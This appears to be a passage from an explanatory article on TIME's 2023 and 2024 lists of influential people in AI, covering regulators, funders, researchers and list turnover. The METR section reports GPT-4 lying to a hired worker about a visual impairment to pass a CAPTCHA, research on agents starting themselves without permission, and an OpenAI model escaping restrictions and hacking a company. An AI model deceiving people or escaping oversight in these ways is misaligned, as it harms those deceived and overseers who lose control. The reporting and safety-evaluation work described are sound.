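Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist also on TIME's list, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, supported the bill because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules to avoid a different law in every state. Other critics said that developers of open-weight models could not meet the shutdown requirement. Wiener had amended the bill so that the requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, but critics still feared that liability would discourage developers from releasing models openly.

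Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when a small model in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous than a large one answering simple questions. Arthur Mensch of Mistral had similarly argued for regulating uses. Neither argument addresses an ability that appears only in the largest models and is dangerous whatever the intended use, such as designing weapons. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

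Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The bill kept CalCompute but dropped the shutdown requirement and the annual audits. The law penalizes companies for breaking their published commitments, but they still decide most of what they commit to.

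### Competition regulators

Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 she opened an inquiry into the partnerships that tie OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the dependence Jacobs described in his letter. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents in such an inquiry. TIME's *Lina Khan* (2024) also reports that she warned that training a model on news or art without consent could break antitrust law, and that she proposed new protections against deepfakes. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the partnerships could lock the start-ups in and give the larger companies access to sensitive information, but did not find that anyone had broken the law. Khan left the FTC that month and now teaches at Columbia Law School.

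Sarah Cardell, the chief executive of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, was investigating the same deals. Her agency had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It can block or undo a merger, but must first show that one company has gained enough influence over another. It found this in Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but concluded that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. A start-up can rely on a large company's computers without that company controlling it, so merger law is a poor tool for dealing with this kind of dependence.

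### The EU, the UN, China and India

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, led work on the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Breton resigned on 16 September, saying that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had asked France to nominate someone else. The duties for developers still took effect in August 2025.

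Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, could propose rules but not impose them. He was preparing for the summit on 22 September 2024 where governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. The compact called for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, and the UN General Assembly established both in August 2025. By then, Gill headed a new UN office for digital and emerging technologies.

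Zhuang Rongwen had the strongest powers of any regulator on the list. He ran the Cyberspace Administration of China, which since August 2023 has required developers to get government approval before releasing a generative model to the public. Booth reported in *Zhuang Rongwen* (2024) that the government had approved more than 40 language models. Approval involves tests described in a February 2024 technical standard. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The second limit prevents developers from passing with a model that refuses everything.

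Those tests are mainly about political control. The law requires AI developers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and a research arm of Zhuang's agency trained a model for internal use on President Xi Jinping's political doctrine. Still, China's system shows that a government can require approval before release while its AI industry grows. Booth put China's share of the world's large-scale models at 25%, second to the US. In mid-September 2024, Zhuang's agency also proposed requiring labels on AI-generated content, and the requirement took effect a year later.

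Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, focused more on building an industry. In March 2024 the government approved about $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission, which included a public supply of at least 10,000 AI processors. His ministry had told companies that month to get permission before releasing untested models. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks of announcing it. Vaishnaw announced an Indian AI safety institute in January 2025.

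### Nonprofit funders, testers and critics

Much of the safety research outside companies and governments depended on funding from Open Philanthropy, whose president was Cari Tuna. The organization gives away the fortune she shares with her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to TIME's *Cari Tuna* (2024), about $400 million of the $3 billion it had donated went to AI. Its grants included $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which came with a seat on OpenAI's board. Tuna and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021.

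Critics said that Open Philanthropy prioritized extreme dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists or escapes control, over present harms such as bias. Tuna replied in a statement that "today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks", because addressing both requires a better understanding of how these systems work. This supports funding research useful for both, but leaves open how to divide money between them. A field with one dominant funder may also neglect questions that the funder finds unimportant. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly to show that it now also advises other donors.

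Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems can deceive people, copy themselves or evade shutdown. Booth's *Beth Barnes* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 hired a human worker online and, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, claimed to have a visual impairment. But the researchers had given it a hint about how to get around the test, so the experiment was better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive than that it could pursue a plan alone.

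Barnes told Booth that fully autonomous systems without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic societal-level risks". She had worked with Anthropic on its promise to take proportionate safety measures, including pausing development, but thought "eventually, we'll need regulation". She also worried that AI would improve faster than people's ability to evaluate it.

METR has since become best known for measuring the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Booth (2026), in a second article titled *Beth Barnes*, wrote that this had doubled every four to seven months since 2023. At that pace, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working month, about 170 hours, would take between two and a half and four and a half years. The measure covers only software tasks, and many jobs demand much better than 50% reliability.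 In a 2025 METR study, AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down.

The risk of losing control of AI also became less speculative. In 2026 METR placed a staff member inside Anthropic to examine whether AI agents could start themselves running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that models might already be able to do this on a small scale or for a short time. An OpenAI model later escaped its restrictions and hacked another company, and Booth reported that METR was helping OpenAI investigate. Barnes was still METR's chief executive in August 2026.

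Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop and surveys the people who build it. In January 2024 she and her colleagues published a survey of 2,778 researchers whose work had appeared at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of those invited responded, and AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters, but the survey does show that such worries were common within the field.

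Grace argued in a 2023 article for TIME that AI is not a true arms race. In an arms race, the side that gets ahead wins, but a country that rushes to build AI it cannot control may lose along with everyone else. Her argument challenges Raimondo's case for always keeping the American lead. Who is right depends on how likely loss of control is and whether governments could trust one another to slow down.

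Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, was more worried about who owns AI. She thought ChatGPT would further concentrate power in a few large companies, and she told TIME that technology policy is about "understanding power" more than neural networks (*Amba Kak*, 2024). In July 2024 she told the Senate that, without rules, AI would continue the "extractive, invasive, and often predatory" data practices of the previous decade. Her institute has called for a regulator of new AI models similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. People who fear corporate power can therefore support approval before release, as can those who fear catastrophe.

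Divya Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say in AI. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles and found it less biased than a model trained on the company's own principles, and about as capable. The public helped choose the model's values, though Anthropic selected the method and decided how to turn the votes into training data.

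### Academics in Canada and China

Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for work on neural networks. By 2024 he was one of the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. He chaired an international scientific report on AI safety for governments, which was published in interim form in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such a system would have no reason to resist people and could check the proposed actions of other AI systems. It's unclear whether it could compete with the autonomous agents that companies want to sell.

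Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, heads the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and his former students founded several Chinese technology companies. According to Pillay's *Andrew Yao* (2024), Yao has warned that future systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help people make weapons of mass destruction. He called for an international AI regulator in autumn 2023. Xi publicly praised his work in 2024, so these were not the views of an outsider. On the day TIME published the list, Yao and Bengio joined Chinese and Western scientists in Venice for the start of a meeting that called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

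Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, advises two Chinese ministries and served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Campbell, in *Zhang Linghan* (2024), credited her with much of China's progress on AI regulation and noted that she was the first-listed author of a draft for a comprehensive AI law. Scholars proposed the draft, and China had not passed such a law by the end of 2025. Zhang wants rules for military AI and wants every country to have a say in global standards. She has argued that the UN should be the most important organization in governing AI, a role that would require the US and China to accept limits on their own work.

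## Who returned, who dropped off and how the two lists differ

Bengio is one of only nine people TIME named in both 2023 and 2024. TIME said 91 of the 100 people on the 2024 list were new, and a comparison of the names on the two lists also shows nine repeats.

| Returning honoree | In 2023 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Leader, OpenAI | Leader, OpenAI |
| Demis Hassabis | Leader, Google DeepMind | Leader, Google DeepMind |
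| Jensen Huang | Leader, Nvidia | Leader, Nvidia |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Leader, Inflection AI | Innovator, Microsoft AI |
| Dario Amodei | Leader, Anthropic | Shaper, Anthropic |
| Eric Schmidt | Shaper, Schmidt Futures | Shaper, Schmidt Futures |
| Yoshua Bengio | Thinker, Mila | Thinker, Mila |
| Ilya Sutskever | Thinker, OpenAI | Thinker, Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Thinker, OpenAI | Thinker, Anthropic |

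Schmidt was a Shaper in 2023, and TIME profiled him again in 2024. In its press release, TIME gave six examples of people on the list for a second time but did not mention him, Sutskever or Leike.

Schmidt completes the count, so it cannot include Meredith Whittaker or Daniela Amodei. Amodei, Anthropic's president, shared an entry with her brother Dario in 2023, but Perrigo profiled him alone in 2024. TIME did invite her to speak at its Dreamforce talks in September 2024, alongside several people on the new list.

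That shared entry probably explains why one newsletter got a different count. Chincha, in *Time's top 100 AI influencers*, counted eight repeats and 188 different names. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) has 97 entries for 100 people because three pairs each shared an entry: the Amodeis, the brothers Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani, and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The 2024 page has 99 entries, and 97 plus 99 minus eight repeats is 188. A spreadsheet would treat "Dario and Daniela Amodei" and "Dario Amodei" as different names, so Chincha most likely missed Dario as a repeat. Counting people instead of entries gives nine repeats and 191 names.

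The same calculation suggests that the 2024 list had 99 entries when TIME published it. If so, two people probably shared an entry that year too, and TIME did not lose a profile when it rebuilt its site.

Reprints of the lists can also introduce errors into the comparison. The Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune published what it called the full 2023 list but left out Huang, so he would look like a newcomer in 2024 to anyone relying on that version.

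### Categories, companies and women

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 25 | 15 |
| Innovators | 23 | 25 |
| Shapers | 27 | 36 |
| Thinkers | 25 | 24 |
| Company heads and founders | 43 | 40 |
| Women and nonbinary people | 41 | 27 to 40 |

The first four rows count people rather than entries. Chincha concluded from the categories that TIME had featured fewer chief executives and more politicians and regulators. The apparent drop in chief executives is mostly an effect of labeling. The Leaders category shrank by ten, but TIME's count of company heads and founders fell only from 43 to 40, because TIME had moved many executives, including Amodei and Suleyman, into other categories.

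The 2024 list included more people from government than the 2023 list, and the names are better evidence of this than TIME's loose categories. Seven people on the 2023 list held public office or ran a government body, including Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, and the US representatives Anna Eshoo and Ted Lieu. The 2024 list had at least 13, counting Amandeep Singh Gill at the UN and the two staff members of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

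The Innovators category stayed about the same size but included far fewer people from the arts in 2024. Nine of the 23 Innovators in 2023 were writers, artists, musicians or filmmakers, including the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the musician Grimes. In 2024 only two of 25 were, the artist Lawrence Lek and the comedian Willonius Hatcher. Among Leaders and Innovators, the number of people from chip companies rose from two in 2023, Huang and Sandra Rivera of Intel, to six in 2024.

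TIME also chose more senior people from the largest companies. The 2023 list included Microsoft's chief technology officer, its chief scientist and a researcher in India, along with Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. In 2024 TIME chose the two companies' chief executives, Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was also new. This fits the argument in Jacobs's letter about the power of the largest companies, but they had been powerful for some time. Microsoft, under Nadella, had first invested in OpenAI five years earlier.

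Chincha reported that the share of women fell from 42% to 29%, but warned that ChatGPT had sorted the names by gender. A recount also shows a decline. The 2023 list had 41 women and nonbinary people, which matches Daily Tribune's figure. For 2024, TIME mentioned only "dozens of women leaders", but its pages and the press coverage identify 27 women and 60 men. Even if the remaining 13 honorees were all women, the total would be 40, one fewer than in 2023. Among Leaders and Innovators alone, the number fell from 17 of 48 (35%) to 8 of 40 (20%).

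All nine returning honorees are men, so TIME kept none of the 41 women and nonbinary people on its first list. The chance of drawing only men in nine random picks from that list was less than 1%, but five of the nine men ran major AI companies or divisions, and men ran nearly all of those. The editors could still have kept prominent women from the first list, such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

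### The people who dropped off

Ninety-one people left the list. The losses were heavy among those who had done most to make AI safety a public issue in 2023:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google that spring so that he could speak freely about the dangers
- Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook
- Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models
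- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone
- Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center and a developer of the technique of training models on human judgments
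- Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute

TIME continued to include people who work on AI risk, adding Beth Barnes, Helen Toner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Katja Grace, Chris Olah and Geoffrey Irving. But the balance shifted from well-known people who warned the public to people who test models, work inside institutions or had fallen out with a company. Barnes's organization, METR, started as a team within Christiano's center.

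Researchers who study harms that AI already causes also dropped off the list. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had co-written a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together by probability without understanding them. Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji had shown that commercial facial recognition systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Margaret Mitchell, Abeba Birhane, Rumman Chowdhury and Kate Crawford were also missing. Amba Kak, who now helps run the institute that Whittaker and Crawford founded, is the clearest successor to this group. Sasha Luccioni's work on the energy that models use belongs to the same tradition. But TIME had filled much of its 2023 Thinkers category with academic critics of the industry, and the best-known of them had no obvious replacement.

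Among people at companies, TIME dropped Elon Musk of xAI, LeCun, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Brockman had started a leave of absence in August 2024, but the other four were still in their jobs.

### Similar roles with new names

TIME often kept a role or an organization and changed the person.

| Role or organization | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
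| European Commission | Margrethe Vestager | Thierry Breton |
| US standards agency, NIST | Elham Tabassi | Elizabeth Kelly |
| UK AI safety body | Ian Hogarth | Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving |
| Content moderators' union | Richard Mathenge | Mophat Okinyi, Kauna Malgwi |
| Salesforce | Clara Shih | Silvio Savarese |
| Cohere | Aidan Gomez | Sara Hooker |
| Youngest honoree | Sneha Revanur, 18 | Francesca Mani, 15 |

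Job changes do not explain the most important of these swaps, because the people listed in 2023 had not left their posts. Vestager and Breton presented the EU's AI Act together in April 2021, and both were still commissioners when TIME published the 2024 list. Tabassi had led the work on NIST's framework for managing AI risks. In February 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Kelly to direct its new AI safety institute and Tabassi to be the institute's chief technology officer. Hogarth still chaired the British institute where Leung and Irving worked.

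Content moderators read and label violent or sexual material so that companies can filter it out, and many of those in Africa work for contractors to American technology companies. Mathenge helped organize the African Content Moderators Union. People of Color in Tech's *TIME100 AI* (2024) includes Okinyi and Malgwi, leaders of the same movement. Okinyi, like Mathenge, had reviewed abusive text in Kenya for OpenAI. Here too, TIME evidently still thought that the people who do this work deserved a place, but it chose different people.

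### Why so many names changed

Jacobs called the 91 new names "an indication of just how quickly this field is changing". Chincha considered that explanation but also suggested that the previous honorees TIME consulted might "just want to see some fresh blood".

If Jacobs is right, most newcomers should owe their influence to something that happened after September 2023, and some clearly do. When TIME made its first list, Kelly's institute did not exist, Kokotajlo had not resigned from OpenAI, and Scott Wiener had not introduced SB 1047. Few people outside AI policy knew of Toner until OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023.

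Many others were as eligible in 2023 as in 2024. At least ten of the 12 new Leaders already held the same job when the first list came out. Wenxuecity notes that Liang Rubo had run ByteDance since November 2021 and that Pichai had run Google since 2015. Khan had chaired the Federal Trade Commission since 2021. Arati Prabhakar had directed the White House science office since October 2022, yet in 2023 TIME chose Alondra Nelson, who had led that office before her.

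A person's influence can grow without a change of job, as Liang's did when ByteDance's chatbot became the most popular in China, so the job dates alone can't test Jacobs's explanation. The people who dropped off the list are a stronger test, because the explanation is right only if they had become less influential, at least compared with the newcomers. A few had, such as Andrew Hopkins, who lost his position as head of the drug-discovery company Exscientia in February 2024. But Christiano had gained influence in government when he became head of AI safety at Kelly's institute in April. Noam Shazeer of the chatbot company Character.AI had returned to Google in August to help lead its main AI models, under a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics a month after TIME left him out.

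TIME also replaced people at different rates across the four categories. It kept five of the 25 Leaders from 2023, three of the 25 Thinkers, one of the 27 Shapers and none of the 23 Innovators. It seems unlikely that all 23 Innovators had fallen out of the top 100 in twelve months, even in a fast-moving field that might produce new inventors every year.

The editors' wish for new names therefore seems to explain most of the turnover. Events in AI better explain which kinds of people were added, particularly the officials and chip executives. The 91% figure is a poor measure of how fast power in AI shifts, because the central companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia, were the same in both years.

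### Musk, Johansson and Kapoor

Musk's absence drew the most complaints, including Herzlich's article. IBTimes UK (2024) quoted a user of X, Musk's social network, who had checked the list in disbelief and pointed out that "my f*cking car drives itself". IBTimes UK also noted that Musk had launched Colossus, a supercomputer for training AI, that same week.

The complaint is partly fair. Colossus had about 100,000 Nvidia processors, which made it one of the largest training clusters in the world. Musk was also suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, and had publicly backed SB 1047. By TIME's standard, he had a better claim than many people on the list. Tesla's driver assistance is a weaker argument for including him, since TIME included Tekedra Mawakana, whose company, Waymo, already ran taxis without drivers.

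It was normal, however, for a 2023 honoree to be dropped. TIME also dropped Hinton and LeCun, which counts against critics' view that leaving out Musk was a deliberate slight. Musk's case is unusual because TIME kept Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of the three leading Western AI labs, but left out Musk, who heads a fast-growing rival.

His absence looked stranger because the list included two film actors, Scarlett Johansson and Anil Kapoor. TIME put them among the "creatives interrogating the influence of AI on society or experimenting with the technology". That description fits Johansson loosely, since she became involved only through the dispute over OpenAI's Sky voice. She had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, and she said Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT and she had declined. OpenAI said it had hired another actress for the Sky voice before approaching Johansson.

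Johansson got what she wanted without suing, but Kapoor went to court. According to India TV (2024), TIME chose him for his "landmark victory" in the Delhi High Court against people who had used AI to copy his likeness without permission, and said the case had set a precedent for others. On 20 September 2023, less than two weeks after the first list came out, the court barred 16 defendants from exploiting his name, image, voice and one of his catchphrases.

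Kapoor's "victory" was an interim order, which the judge issued before the defendants had argued their side. The same court had also protected the actor Amitabh Bachchan's name and voice in 2022, though that case was not mainly about AI. But other Indian performers soon won similar orders. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court stopped several companies from offering AI copies of the singer Arijit Singh's voice. Kapoor influenced the law, which made him a reasonable choice for a list that also includes legislators and regulators.

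### The 2025 and 2026 lists

Musk and Fei-Fei Li, both absent in 2024, returned in 2025 on TIME's third list. Their return suggests that a one-year absence is weak evidence about a person's lasting importance.

TIME also kept replacing people on the list with others from the same organizations. The AI Now Institute (2025) announced that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was on the 2025 list, a year after Kak. The fourth list, published in August 2026, includes Arvind Raman of NIST, the agency that Tabassi represented in 2023 and Kelly in 2024.
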